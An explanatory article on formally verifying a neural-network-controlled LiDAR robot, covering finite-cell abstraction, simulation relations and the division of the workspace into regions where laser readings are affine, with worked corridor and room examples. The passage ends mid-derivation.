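# Verifying a neural-network-controlled robot with finite state abstraction and backward reachability

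## The robot, its neural controller and the safety question

Formal verification means proving, usually with a solver's help, that a system meets a stated requirement in every case its model allows. For a robot steered by a neural network, the obvious requirement is that it never hits anything. This is hard to prove for two reasons. The network's weights come from training rather than an engineer's design, so there is no design argument to check. The robot can also start from infinitely many positions and speeds, so they can't all be tested. One way to handle the second problem is to divide the robot's possible states into finitely many cells, work out which cells the controller can move the robot between, and mark every cell from which a collision can follow. The modelled robot never collides if it starts in an unmarked cell.

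Sun, Khedr and Shoukry (2018), in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems*, applied this idea to a robot that navigates with a LiDAR scanner, which measures distances by laser. All three, then at the University of Maryland, College Park, posted the first version in October 2018 and published a revised one in Montreal in April 2019 at HSCC, a conference on systems that mix computation with physical motion. In 2018 they contrasted their work mainly with research that examined networks in isolation. Sun, Khedr and Shoukry (2019), under the same title, claim somewhat less. They credit several other groups with methods that treat a network and a physical system together, and base their claim to novelty on the sensor. In their model the network receives laser readings, and the proof has to cover how those readings arise.

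### Robot, scanner and network

The state x of the robot is a list of n real numbers that holds everything needed to predict its next move. For a small drone flying at constant height, x could consist of two coordinates for position and two for velocity. The symbol ζ(x) stands for the position part alone, a point in the plane. Time runs in steps, and from one step to the next the state changes by the rule

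x' = Ax + Bu

where u is the control input (for the drone, say, an acceleration in each direction) and the matrices A and B describe the physics. In the drone's case they record only that the new position is the old one plus velocity times the length of the step, and that the new velocity is the old one plus acceleration times the same length. Real robots rarely obey a linear rule like this. Sun and colleagues cover some nonlinear ones too, namely those for which a change of variables and a suitable inner control law make the motion linear.

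The robot moves in a workspace that is a bounded convex polygon containing polygonal obstacles. The workspace boundary also counts as an obstacle.

A LiDAR scanner sends out laser beams and measures how far each one travels before it hits something. The modelled scanner has N beams, spread evenly over the full circle. Beam i, which points in direction θᵢ and travels a distance rᵢ, contributes the pair (rᵢ cos θᵢ, rᵢ sin θᵢ), the displacement from the robot to the point the beam hits. For example, a beam at 45 degrees that meets a wall after 2 metres contributes (1.41, 1.41). The LiDAR image d(x) is the list of all N pairs, or 2N numbers, so a scanner with 270 beams yields 540 numbers at every step.

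Sun and colleagues assume that the scanner always faces the same way, as it does on a quadrotor that holds its yaw angle constant. The image then depends only on position, so the network receives no information about velocity. It gives the drone the same command at a given point however fast the drone is moving, although whether that command is safe may well depend on the speed.

The controller f is a network of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each neuron in the first layer takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the LiDAR image, adds a constant, and applies the function max(0, t), which passes a positive t on unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The second layer does the same to the outputs of the first, and so on through L layers. A last layer takes weighted sums without the max, and its outputs are the control input. With superscripts as layer numbers (they are not powers),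 this reads:

h¹ = max(0, W⁰d + w⁰)

h² = max(0, W¹h¹ + w¹), and so on up to hᴸ

u = Wᴸhᴸ + wᴸ

The matrices W and vectors w are learned, for instance by imitating an expert who drove the robot by hand, and stay fixed during verification.

Every neuron is thus in one of two phases, active (it passes its input on) or inactive (it outputs zero). Fixing the phase of every neuron removes the max operations and reduces the network to an affine function of the image (a linear function plus a constant), which is easy to reason about. But M neurons allow 2ᴹ phase assignments, which is over four billion for a network of 32 neurons.

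Substituting the controller and the sensor into the equation of motion gives the closed-loop system:

x' = Ax + B f(d(x))

Only x appears on the right-hand side. Each state has exactly one successor, so the starting state x₀ determines the whole trajectory.

### The question and the form of its answer

Sun and colleagues call a trajectory safe if, at every time step t = 0, 1, 2, …, the robot's position is outside every obstacle and off the workspace boundary. They aim to compute a set X_safe of initial states from which every trajectory is safe.

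In a one-dimensional example, a robot stands at position p in a corridor with walls at 0 and 10 metres. It measures the distance r = 10 − p to the wall ahead, and a network with a single neuron commands a forward move of u = 1.5 × max(0, r − 2) metres, so that p' = p + u. From p = 5 the robot moves 4.5 metres to 9.5, where the neuron is inactive and the command is zero, so the robot stays there. From p = 1 the network commands a move of 10.5 metres, which takes the robot through the wall. The boundary is p = 4, from which the robot lands exactly on the wall, so the safe starting positions are 4 < p < 10.

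An operator can use the set of safe starting states to decide where to switch the robot on. A yes-or-no answer about the robot's safety would be less useful here, because the answer would be no even though half the corridor is safe to start from. If the robot's state includes velocity, the same position may be in the set at low speed and outside it at high speed.

The problem as stated does not require the largest such set, so even the empty set solves it. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm may not find the largest one, so the value of an answer depends on how many of the truly safe states it includes.

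The other demanding feature is the unbounded horizon. Many methods push a set of starting states forward through the closed loop, one step at a time, and stop after a chosen number of steps. Tran, Xiang and Johnson (2020) surveyed the field in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems* and found mostly finite-time guarantees. They mention that barrier certificates can provide guarantees without a time limit. A barrier certificate is a function whose values show that no trajectory can cross from the starting states to the unsafe ones. A finite-time guarantee may be enough for a manoeuvre with a natural end, such as an emergency stop, but it gives little assurance about a robot that patrols a building all day, because the robot could still crash after the last verified step.

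### Why checking the network alone is not enough

Most tools for neural network verification address a narrower question. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) gives a definition typical of the literature, in which the task is to show that the outputs satisfy certain properties for all inputs in a specified set. This is a network-level property, whereas collision avoidance is a system-level property because it concerns the states the robot passes through.

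The toy robot shows that a network can have a sensible-looking property without making the robot safe. Whenever the wall is within 2 metres, the network commands a move of zero, which is easy to prove from its formula for every possible input. The robot still crashes from p = 1, because the property does not limit how far a single move can carry it when the wall is more than 2 metres away.

The same thing happens with ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers compressed its large table of turn advisories into 45 small ReLU networks. A typical network-level property requires a turn whenever an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, instead analysed the aircraft and the networks together, under the generous assumptions of perfect sensors, instant obedience to every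 advisory, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Their search usually took less than a minute to find a near mid-air collision. In one case the network commanded a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but the aircraft was too slow for the turn to help. In another, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the network turned it back in.

Another difficulty is that, as Sun and colleagues point out, there is no widely accepted mathematical specification of correct behaviour for a neural network. This is partly why researchers settled for simple bounds on outputs. A requirement that a robot not touch an obstacle is much easier to write down. The two lines of research have remained separate, though. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) still describes the tools in VNN-COMP, a competition for network verifiers that began in 2020, as analysing networks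 in isolation while a separate community works on closed loops.

Checking the network alone can be sufficient if the property checked comes from a proof about the motion. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) do this for a car on a highway in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*. Their introductory example is a car whose position p must stay positive, with a controller that chooses a new velocity v at least every T seconds. If every choice satisfies p + Tv > 0, the car stays safe forever, so one only needs to check that the network's output satisfies this inequality whenever p > 0. The matching condition for the toy robot is u < r (the robot never moves as far as the wall), and the toy network violates it exactly where p ≤ 4.

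But someone has to find the condition first. For the highway model, Prebet and colleagues had to work out by hand which control choices are safe, and they note that realistic models usually lead to nonlinear conditions with a logical structure that ordinary network verifiers do not accept. Users of the cell-based method don't have to derive such a condition because the method computes the safe set itself, but this takes a lot of computation.

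### Testing, falsification and proof

Testing is a less demanding way to gain confidence in a robot than verification. Sun and colleagues use the word to mean running the network on inputs chosen to exercise as much of it as possible, for example by activating as many neurons as possible. Testing can expose defects, but it covers only the inputs tried. Like network-level proofs, it also examines the network alone, so it doesn't show whether the whole robot is safe.

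Falsification works on the whole system. An engineer builds a simulation, varies conditions such as object positions or light strength, and steers the search towards a violation of the safety requirement until the search finds one. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues describe the wider family of such methods, which need no access to the inside of the system and can also look for the most likely failure or estimate the probability of failure. They argue that autonomous systems are often too complex for formal verification, and that real-world trials can be too dangerous during development.

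Falsification can show conclusively that a simulated system is unsafe by finding a crash, but failing to find one can be weak evidence of safety. Bak and Tran ran 150 million random simulations of ACAS Xu encounters in which the two aircraft start at different altitudes and close vertically. They found an average of 0.07 collisions per 1.5 million runs, or about seven in total, so most batches of 1.5 million must have contained none even though the system was unsafe. In those collisions, the own aircraft flew no faster than 343 feet per second. By working backwards from collision states, Bak and Tran also found a collision in which it flew at 964 feet per second.

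Formal verification, by contrast, can fail to certify states that are safe. A successful proof covers every state in the certified set, including those that sampling would miss. But a state outside that set may be dangerous, or verification may simply have failed to prove it safe, and the proof applies to the robot only as far as the model describes it accurately. Verification also takes a lot of computation. Tran and colleagues judged in 2020 that it could not yet handle networks that process perception, and recommended falsification for them because it scales better. That seems right for cameras, but a LiDAR scanner among known polygons is an easier case because geometry determines exactly what it measures, and the method described here depends on this.

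Sun and colleagues divide the workspace into regions within which each laser beam always hits the same edge, so the LiDAR image is an affine function of position in each region. They divide the other dimensions of the state space, such as velocity, into small intervals. A cell combines one region with one interval per dimension. For pairs of cells, a solver searches for a state in the first whose successor lies in the second, and they draw an arrow from the first to the second unless the solver rules out such a state. The resulting finite graph matches every step of the closed-loop system (a simulation relation). They mark the cells that touch an obstacle or the boundary as unsafe, then repeatedly add every cell with an arrow into an unsafe one until the unsafe set stops growing. X_safe consists of the states in the remaining cells.

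## Replacing the continuous state space with finitely many cells

The finite graph of cells is a coarse model of the robot. It must include every move the robot can make, so the only errors allowed are extra moves that the robot cannot make.

### Transition systems

The robot and the graph are both transition systems. A transition system consists of a set of states and a rule that gives each state's successors, the states that can come next. *Modeling & Control of Hybrid Systems* (Mazo, 2020) uses a traffic light as an example. Its five states are red, red with amber, green, amber, and black for a light that has stopped working. The first four form a cycle. Black can follow any of them because the light may fail at any time, and red follows black because the light turns red after a repair. In a deterministic system, each state has exactly one successor. The traffic light is nondeterministic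 because green, for example, can be followed by amber or black, and the model does not specify which.

Sun and colleagues write a transition system as a pair (X, δ), where X is the set of states and δ(x) is the set of successors of x. The closed-loop robot is deterministic, with δ(x) = Ax + B f(d(x)). Textbook definitions have more parts. The one in *Verification and Control of Hybrid Systems* (Tabuada, 2009) has six, including inputs, initial states and outputs (the externally visible part of a state). The closed-loop robot needs no separate inputs because the network chooses them, and the initial states are what the method is meant to find.

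### A corridor with eight cells

Consider a corridor 8 metres long with a wall at each end. A robot at position p has a single laser beam, which measures the distance d = 8 − p to the far wall. Its network has two neurons and commands the move

u = 0.5 × max(0, d) + 1.5 × max(0, 4 − d) − 2.5

so that the robot's next position is p' = p + u. The first neuron is active throughout the corridor, while the second is active only within 4 metres of the far wall. Substituting 8 − p for d gives one formula for each half:

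p' = 0.5p + 1.5 up to p = 4

p' = 2p − 4.5 beyond p = 4

This robot is badly trained. It stands still at p = 3 and at p = 4.5. If it starts below 4.5, it eventually approaches 3. In the far half, its distance from 4.5 doubles at every step, so a robot that starts even slightly above 4.5 eventually drives into the far wall.

Eight cells, each a metre long, divide the corridor. Cell 1 holds the positions from 0 up to but not including 1, cell 2 holds those from 1 up to but not including 2, and so on, except that cell 8 also includes position 8. The relation Q is the set of pairs (p, s) for which position p lies in cell s, so (4.3, 5) belongs to Q and (4.3, 6) does not.

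The arrows of the graph all come from one rule. There is an arrow s → s' if at least one state in s has its successor in s'. Because each formula for p' is a straight line, the two ends of a cell show where the whole cell goes:

| Cell | Positions | Next positions | Arrows to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 1.5 to 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 to 2 | 2 to 2.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 to 3 | 2.5 to 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 to 4 | 3 to 3.5 | 4 |
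| 5 | 4 to 5 | 3.5 to 5.5 | 4, 5, 6 |
| 6 | 5 to 6 | 5.5 to 7.5 | 6, 7, 8 |
| 7 | 6 to 7 | 7.5 to 9.5 | 8, outside |
| 8 | 7 to 8 | 9.5 to 11.5 | outside |

The extra node, the outside state, stands for every position beyond the corridor, and without it cell 8 would have no arrow at all.

Cell 5 has three successors even though the robot is deterministic. The formula for the far half doubles lengths, so this one-metre cell maps to the two-metre stretch from 3.5 to 5.5, which overlaps three cells. Positions from 4 to 4.25 go to cell 4, those from 4.25 to 4.75 stay in cell 5, and those from 4.75 to 5 go to cell 6. The graph is nondeterministic only because it records which cell the robot is in but not its position within the cell.

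### Arrows that may be taken and arrows that must be

An arrow generally means that the robot may make the move, since the rule requires only one state that does. But cell 1 has only one arrow, and every position in the cell has a successor, so a robot there must go to cell 2. Likewise, a robot in cell 8 must leave the corridor.

If no path through the graph leads from a cell to a collision, a robot that starts in the cell cannot crash, and the weaker kind of arrow is enough to prove this. Proving that a crash is certain requires every path from the cell to end in one, as in cell 7, where both arrows lead to a collision. In *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025) sort the cells of a similar graph into those that are sure to meet the requirement, those that can never meet it, and those that remain undecided. In one of their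 examples, a simulated robot with 24 range readings has a safe and an unsafe trajectory that start in the same cell near an obstacle. Cell 5 of the corridor is undecided for the same reason.

Arrows can also form paths that no robot follows. Cell 6 has an arrow to itself because a robot at 5.1 moves to 5.7. But only robots below 5.25 stay in cell 6 for another step, and they all move to 5.5 or beyond, so they leave on the next step. A robot therefore never spends more than two time steps in a row in cell 6, although the graph contains a path that stays there forever.

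This loop is harmless for collision avoidance, since a path that stays in cell 6 never reaches a wall. It is a problem when the robot must eventually arrive somewhere. Reed and colleagues had this problem with a three-dimensional system that always settles near the origin. When they built the graph from sampled data, uncertainty about the slow-moving coordinates left cells with arrows to themselves, and they could not prove that the system arrives there. A graph built from the known equations was enough to prove this for the entire state space.

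### The two conditions of a simulation relation

Conclusions about the graph carry over to the robot because Q is a simulation relation. In the definition that Sun and colleagues use, this means that Q meets two conditions:

1. For every state x of the robot there is a cell s such that (x, s) belongs to Q.
2. For every pair (x, s) in Q, if the robot moves from x to x', then s has an arrow to some cell s' such that (x', s') belongs to Q.

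The first condition ensures that the cells leave no gap in the corridor. If there were a gap, a robot could start in it and nothing in the graph would correspond to its state. The second ensures that the graph contains a path matching the robot's movement, however long the robot runs. After each matched step, the new state and the new cell again form a pair in Q, so the condition applies again. For example, a robot that starts at 4.9 moves to 5.3, 6.1, 7.7 and then 10.9, and the graph contains the matching path 5 → 6 → 7 → 8 → outside.

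The rule for drawing arrows satisfies the second condition automatically. If x lies in s and its successor lies in s', then x is the one state required for an arrow from s to s'. Extra arrows break neither condition, but a missing arrow can. For example, only a quarter of the positions in cell 5 have successors in cell 6. A robot that starts at 4.9 is in that quarter, so deleting the arrow 5 → 6 would leave its trajectory without a counterpart in the graph.

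Tabuada's definition also requires a state and its cell to have the same output. If the output recorded whether the robot touches a wall, cell 1 would violate this condition, because the robot touches the wall only at position 0 in that cell. Sun and colleagues leave outputs out of the definition and instead treat a whole cell as unsafe if any state in it is a collision.

### From Milner's programs to hybrid systems

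Simulation comes from research on computer programs. Robin Milner set it out in two handwritten memos at Swansea in 1970 and 1971, described in *where simulation came from* (2025). He had noticed that programmers often store data in an awkward form for speed while still thinking in terms of a more natural one. He wanted to make explicit how the real program corresponds to what he called "the ideal program that never got written". A proof that the ideal program is correct then also applies to the real one.

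Milner (1971), in *An Algebraic Definition of Simulation Between Programs*, combined the two memos. In Milner's memo, the real program simulates the ideal one. The meaning of "simulates" has since reversed, and in Tabuada's usage the simplified system simulates the detailed one, so the cell graph simulates the robot. In both usages, the proof is about the simpler system and the conclusion is about the more detailed one.

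Davide Sangiorgi suggests, in a 2009 history quoted in *Where simulation came from*, that Milner's most important contribution may have been a proof technique: writing down the pairs of related states and checking the conditions for each pair separately. The same technique makes the robot problem manageable, because a solver only has to reason about a single step between two cells, not a whole trajectory.

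Step-by-step matching is stricter than comparing complete histories. Tabuada shows this with two models of a bus fare machine. The second model can produce every output sequence of the first, but there is no simulation relation from the first to the second. After a card swipe, the first model can either go idle or accept a coin, while each state that the second could be in allows only one of these moves. A failed check of the two conditions therefore doesn't always mean that the behaviours differ.

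Milner and David Park later introduced bisimulation, which requires each step of the robot to have a matching arrow and each arrow out of a cell to have a matching step from every state in that cell. The graph is then an exact substitute for the robot for any behaviour that can be described in terms of the cells. In 1990 Rajeev Alur and David Dill showed that finite substitutes of this kind exist for timed automata, which are finite-state machines equipped with clocks. This result led researchers to look for other hybrid systems (systems that combine discrete switching with continuous motion) that have finite substitutes.

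In *Discrete abstractions of hybrid systems*, Alur, Henzinger and colleagues (2000) survey classes of hybrid system that one can replace with a purely discrete system while preserving every property that temporal logic can define. Temporal logic is a formal language for requirements such as "never" and "eventually". The replacement is possible because each class is restricted. Timed and rectangular systems allow only simple continuous motion, while o-minimal systems allow richer motion but restrict the discrete jumps.

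### Why the robot gets a simulation and not a bisimulation

Tabuada proves that a graph with "at least one state" arrows always simulates the original system. He also shows that the two are bisimilar exactly when any two states in the same cell can move to the same set of cells. For a deterministic robot, this means that all the states in a cell must move to the same cell, so each cell has exactly one outgoing arrow. In the corridor, cells 5, 6 and 7 do not meet this condition.

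Splitting the cells until each has only one arrow would take infinitely many cuts. Cell 7 has two arrows because positions above 6.25 lead beyond the wall and the rest lead to cell 8. A cut at 6.25 leaves one arrow for each part, but cell 6 then needs a cut at 5.375, the position from which the robot lands on 6.25. That cut requires another at 4.9375, and so on, with the cuts getting ever closer to 4.5.

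Every other finite division that keeps the outside separate from the corridor has the same problem. A robot that starts above 6.25 leaves the corridor in one step. Between 5.375 and 6.25 it takes two steps, between 4.9375 and 5.375 it takes three, and the number rises without limit as the start approaches 4.5 from above. In a bisimulation, states that share a cell pass through the same sequence of cells and so leave at the same step. Each of the infinitely many possible step counts therefore needs its own cell. Since even a robot with one coordinate and two neurons can lack a finite bisimulation, there is good reason to settle for simulation.

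Replacing the state space with cells makes negative results inconclusive. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, distinguish complete abstractions, where a result holds for the abstraction if and only if it holds for the original system, from sound ones, where only a positive result carries over. The corridor graph is sound but not complete. A robot at 4.3 is safe, but we cannot prove this from the graph because cell 5 also has a path to the outside.

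### Cells for the LiDAR robot

In the full problem, a cell has to fix more than a stretch of corridor. Sun and colleagues take the state space to be a box, in which each coordinate xᵢ has a lower limit aᵢ and an upper limit bᵢ. They divide the workspace into r regions and each coordinate other than position into intervals of length ε. A cell is then a list of whole numbers

s = (k₁, k₃, …, kₙ)

in which k₁ is the number of a region, from 1 to r, and each further kᵢ is the number of an interval. There is no k₂ because k₁ takes the place of both position coordinates. In the other n − 2 dimensions the intervals combine into hypercubes of side ε. The pair (x, s) belongs to Q when the position ζ(x) lies in region k₁ and, for every i from 3 to n,

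aᵢ + ε(kᵢ − 1) ≤ xᵢ < aᵢ + εkᵢ

If a drone's two velocity coordinates each range from −1 to 1 metre per second, then ε = 0.25 divides each range into 8 intervals, the third of which runs from −0.5 to −0.25. This gives 64 squares in the velocity plane, so a workspace with 100 regions gives 6,400 cells. Halving ε would quadruple that number.

Plain intervals are enough for velocity, which does not affect the LiDAR image. A regular grid would not work for position, because its cell boundaries do not follow the places where a beam passes from one edge to another.

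Neighbouring regions share an edge, and a robot exactly on that edge belongs to two cells. Q allows this because it is a relation, so it can pair one state with more than one cell. The second condition then applies to both pairs, so each of the two cells must have an arrow that matches the robot's next step.

Sun and colleagues can leave the laser readings out of the cells because the robot's position and the known map determine every reading. Reed and colleagues do not assume known equations of motion, and they include the readings in the state. Their robot's state has 26 dimensions (2 position coordinates and 24 readings), so even two intervals per dimension would give about 67 million cells. They therefore train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into fewer numbers, to reduce the 26 dimensions to 2, and then divide the compressed space into cells.

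They also learn the compressed motion from samples, so their arrows need a safety margin. They draw an arrow from one cell to another if the first cell's predicted image comes within an error bound of the second. They certified about 48 per cent of the compressed space for a requirement to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. Their guarantee holds with a stated confidence of at least 99.99 per cent and depends on assumptions about how smooth the motion is. Sun and colleagues instead derive their arrows from the model's equations, with no statistical element.

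To find those arrows, Sun and colleagues start with an arrow from every cell to every cell and delete those that the solver rules out. In the corridor, this method would start with 72 arrows, from eight cells to nine possible targets, and end with the 13 in the table. If the solver ran out of time on a pair of cells, the arrow between them would stay, which might make the method reject a safe cell but could not make it accept an unsafe one.

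## Dividing the workspace so that LiDAR readings are affine in position

To decide whether an arrow belongs between two cells, a solver needs a formula for the robot's next state. The equation of motion is linear, and the network is affine once we fix the phase of every neuron. The sensor is harder to model because no single formula gives the distance to the nearest obstacle along a beam everywhere in the workspace.

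Suppose a room measures 8 metres from west to east and 4 metres from south to north. Let x and y be the coordinates of the robot's position ζ, measured from the south-west corner (so x is not the whole state here). A wedge-shaped obstacle stands against the south wall, with corners at (6, 0), (7, 0) and (7, 2). Its slanted side lies on the line y = 2x − 12. A robot at x = 3 has one beam that points due east. At y = 1.9 the beam hits the slanted side after 3.95 metres. At y = 2.1 it passes just north of the wedge and hits the east wall after 5 metres. The reading jumps by a metre as the robot crosses y = 2, so no single affine function of position can describe it.

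### The reading from a single edge

As long as the beam stays on one edge, the formula is simple. A beam that leaves position ζ in direction e (a vector of length 1) reaches the point ζ + r e after r metres. The points z on the edge all satisfy an equation n·z = c, where n is a vector perpendicular to the edge, c is a constant, and the dot stands for the sum n₁z₁ + n₂z₂. Substituting the hit point for z gives n·ζ + r(n·e) = c, and therefore

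r = (c − n·ζ) / (n·e)

The LiDAR image contains the displacement from the robot to the hit point, which is r e:

d = e (c − n·ζ) / (n·e) = Pζ + Q

with P = −e nᵀ/(n·e) and Q = c e/(n·e). Here e nᵀ is the 2 × 2 matrix whose entries are products of a coordinate of e and a coordinate of n, and Q is a vector that has nothing to do with the relation Q between states and cells. Neither P nor Q depends on the robot's position, so the reading is affine.

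For the eastward beam, e = (1, 0). The east wall has the equation x = 8, so n = (1, 0) and c = 8, and the distance is r = 8 − x. We can write the equation of the slanted side as 2x − y = 12, so n = (2, −1) and c = 12. Then n·e = 2 and

r = (12 − 2x + y)/2 = 6 − x + y/2

From (3, 1), for instance, the beam hits the wedge at (6.5, 1), so the distance is 3.5 metres. The reading depends on y even though the beam points due east, because the slanted side gets further away as the robot moves north.

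The formula doesn't apply when n·e = 0, i.e. when the beam is parallel to the edge. This case doesn't matter, because such a beam can only touch the edge if the robot is on the line containing the edge. The formula still applies to beams that are nearly parallel, but their readings are very sensitive to the robot's position. If a beam meets a wall at an angle of 1 degree, moving the robot one centimetre towards the wall shortens the reading by about 57 centimetres.

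Sun and colleagues reach the same conclusion differently. They write the hit point as (1 − ν)a + νb, where a and b are the edge's endpoints, and solve for ν using the tangent of the beam's angle. Their published algebra contains several errors, and Sun (2022) repeats them in *Safe Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Systems*. For example, when a beam points due north, the printed formula divides by the difference between the endpoints' y-coordinates, which is zero for any wall that runs from west to east. The map is still affine, as they claim, but the printed coefficients are not reliable enough to use in a program.

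The derivation works only if the edges are straight. The distance to a round pillar involves a square root, so it isn't affine on any region from which the beam hits the pillar. Replacing the pillar with a slightly larger polygon would change the readings, so the proof would be about a network that receives different inputs from the real one, even though the larger shape would be a cautious choice for checking collisions.

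It also needs an exact sensor. Sun and colleagues assume a noiseless scanner but mention that their framework could include bounded noise. A camera is a much harder case because, as *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) points out, vision-based systems lack a comparable mathematical model.

### Imaging-adapted regions

Sun and colleagues call a region imaging-adapted if each beam keeps hitting the same edge wherever the robot is in the region. The values of n and c for each beam's edge then hold throughout the region, so the whole LiDAR image is an affine function of position there. The room as a whole is not imaging-adapted because the eastward beam hits the slanted side from some positions and the east wall from others.

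They divide the workspace into such regions in three steps:

1. From every vertex of the workspace and the obstacles, draw a segment in the direction opposite to each beam, and stop where it first hits an obstacle or the boundary.
2. Find all the points where these segments and the existing edges cross.
3. Treat the result as a map of lines, and take each area that the lines enclose as a region.

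When the robot is on one of the new segments, one of its LiDAR beams points exactly at a vertex, so a small move may change which edge that beam hits.

Suppose the robot in the room has four beams, which point east, north, west and south. Many of the segments from the first step run along a wall or the side of the wedge and so don't divide the workspace, but four do. Three start at the tip of the wedge at (7, 2) and run west to (0, 2), east to (8, 2) and north to (7, 4). The fourth runs north from the wedge's western corner at (6, 0) to (6, 4), crossing the westward segment at (6, 2).

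To find the enclosed areas, Sun and colleagues trace the lines from one crossing or corner to the next, always taking the rightmost turn. For example, a path north from (6, 0) turns right at (6, 2), continues east to (7, 2), and turns sharply right down the slanted side to its starting point, enclosing a triangle. Repeating the procedure gives six regions. The wedge is a seventh area, which needs no sensor formula because a robot inside it has already collided.

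| Region | Position | East | North | West | South |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x from 0 to 6, y from 0 to 2 | 6 − x + y/2 | 4 − y | x | y |
| B | triangle (6, 0), (6, 2), (7, 2) | 6 − x + y/2 | 4 − y | x | y − 2x + 12 |
| C | x from 7 to 8, y from 0 to 2 | 8 − x | 4 − y | x − 7 | y |
| D | x from 0 to 6, y from 2 to 4 | 8 − x | 4 − y | x | y |
| E | x from 6 to 7, y from 2 to 4 | 8 − x | 4 − y | x | y − 2x + 12 |
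| F | x from 7 to 8, y from 2 to 4 | 8 − x | 4 − y | x | y |

The last four columns give the distance each beam measures. Some readings jump at a border and others only change slope. Between A and B, the southward beam moves from the south wall to the slanted side. Both formulas give y at x = 6, so the reading is continuous, but in B it falls by 2 metres for every metre the robot moves east. Between E and F, the same beam moves past the tip of the wedge, and its reading jumps by 2 metres.

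Sun and colleagues finish by taking the convex hull of each area, the smallest convex shape that contains it. The solver needs convex regions because it describes each one by a list of linear inequalities. With a single beam, the hull could include space outside the area. For example, if the robot had only the eastward beam, C, D, E and F would merge into one L-shaped area, and its convex hull would cover most of the wedge. With two or more beams spread evenly around the circle, the segments from every obstacle corner are at most 180 degrees apart. No area then has an inward-pointing corner, so the areas are already convex and taking the hull doesn't change them.

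### Why a beam cannot change edges inside a region

As the robot moves in a straight line between two positions in a region, each beam keeps its direction and its hit point slides along an edge. A beam can change edges if its hit point reaches a vertex at the end of the edge, or if another obstacle gets in the way. Since the obstacle is a polygon and the beam doesn't rotate, the beam first touches it at a vertex or along a whole side, which has a vertex at each end.

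Either way, at some moment the beam runs from the robot to a vertex with nothing in between, which puts the robot on the segment drawn backwards from that vertex. But no such segment passes through the inside of a region, because the segments separate the regions. The beam therefore hits the same edge from every position inside the region.

The segments can stop at the first obstacle because, beyond it, the obstacle blocks the beam from reaching the vertex, so the vertex can no longer affect the reading. If a segment only grazes another obstacle's corner, that corner is also a vertex, and another segment starts there and continues in the same direction.

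Sun and colleagues give a different proof, by contradiction. They assume that one beam hits two different edges from the same region. They argue that the segments drawn from the ends of each edge must lie on the region's border. All these segments are parallel, and a convex polygon has at most two parallel sides in any one direction, so the two edges must be the same. However, these segments don't always lie on the border. In region D, the northward beam hits the north wall, whose eastern end is at (8, 4). The segment from that end runs down the east wall, 2 metres from D. Their result is correct, but this step is not, and the sliding argument avoids it.

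A region's formula can be wrong on its border. From (3, 2), the eastward beam touches the tip of the wedge after 4 metres. A's formula gives 4, but D's gives 5. D therefore satisfies the definition only if we exclude its southern border, whereas Sun and colleagues include that border in both regions. An implementation can usually avoid the mismatch by assigning each border to the region whose formula is correct there.

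### How long the division takes

Let M be the number of segments after the first step, including the edges of the workspace and obstacles, and let I be the number of points where the segments cross. Sun and colleagues state a running time of O(M log M + I log M).

The bound comes from the plane-sweep algorithm, a standard method in computational geometry. A horizontal line moves down the plane, and the algorithm keeps a list of the segments the line currently meets, ordered from left to right. Two segments must become neighbours in this list before they can cross, so the algorithm only tests neighbours. The list changes only at the ends of segments and at crossings, so the line can jump from one of these points to the next. There are at most 2M ends and I crossings. A balanced search tree keeps the time for each update proportional to log M, which gives the stated bound.

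The alternative is to test every pair of segments, which takes M(M − 1)/2 tests for M segments, although Sun and colleagues say it would take exponential time in the number of beams and vertices. A scanner with 270 beams in a workspace with 12 vertices gives at most 3,252 segments, or about 5.3 million pairs, which a computer can test quickly. The sweep is much faster when few segments cross. If almost all of them cross, the number of crossings I is close to M²/2 and the sweep has no advantage.

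They also write that the number of regions grows exponentially. This cannot be right, because an algorithm that lists every region within the stated time cannot produce exponentially many. The number of regions is at most roughly proportional to M + I. For a given set of obstacles, it therefore grows at most roughly as the square of the number of beams, and their measured counts grow at about that rate.

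The bound does not cover the affine maps. Each region needs one map per beam, and finding them only requires picking one position inside the region, checking which edge each beam hits from there, and substituting that edge's n and c into the formulas for P and Q.

The later solver queries take a lot of computation when there are many regions, so Sun and colleagues also compute a coarser division that uses only a few of the beams, which they call primary lasers. In the example, keeping only the eastward and westward beams would merge A with B, and D with E and F, leaving three regions. The southward reading has no single formula in a merged region, so a transition check cannot use one as its starting region. It can still use one as the destination, because the network's command depends on the reading where the robot starts, not where it arrives.

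### Splitting regions further

If each beam hits the same edge from everywhere in a region, it also does so from everywhere in any part of that region. Dividing an imaging-adapted region into smaller convex pieces therefore always gives imaging-adapted pieces, with the same P and Q as the original region. Joining imaging-adapted regions may produce a region that is not imaging-adapted, as the primary lasers show.

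This freedom matters because the regions may be far too large. Without the wedge, the four beams would leave the whole room as one region. The wedge divides the room into six regions, but each still touches a wall or the wedge. If these regions were used as cells, the method would reject all of them before considering how the robot moves, because one collision state makes a whole cell unsafe.

Laying a grid of one-metre squares over the six regions solves this problem. Ten of the squares touch neither a wall nor the wedge. Five of them are in A and five in D, so their sensor formulas are already known. The robot's safety in those squares then depends on its network and its motion. A scanner with many beams produces smaller regions without a grid, since its segments cross the room at many angles. But the size of these regions still depends on the positions of the vertices and the angles of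 the beams, which may not suit the robot's motion. Reducing ε doesn't help, because ε affects only coordinates other than position.

### Why the scanner must keep its heading

In the formula for d, the direction e is a constant. If the scanner turned with the robot, e would depend on the state. Suppose that the beam that originally pointed east has turned through an angle φ towards the north, so that e = (cos φ, sin φ). For a wall on the line x = 8, the distance becomes

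r = (8 − x) / cos φ

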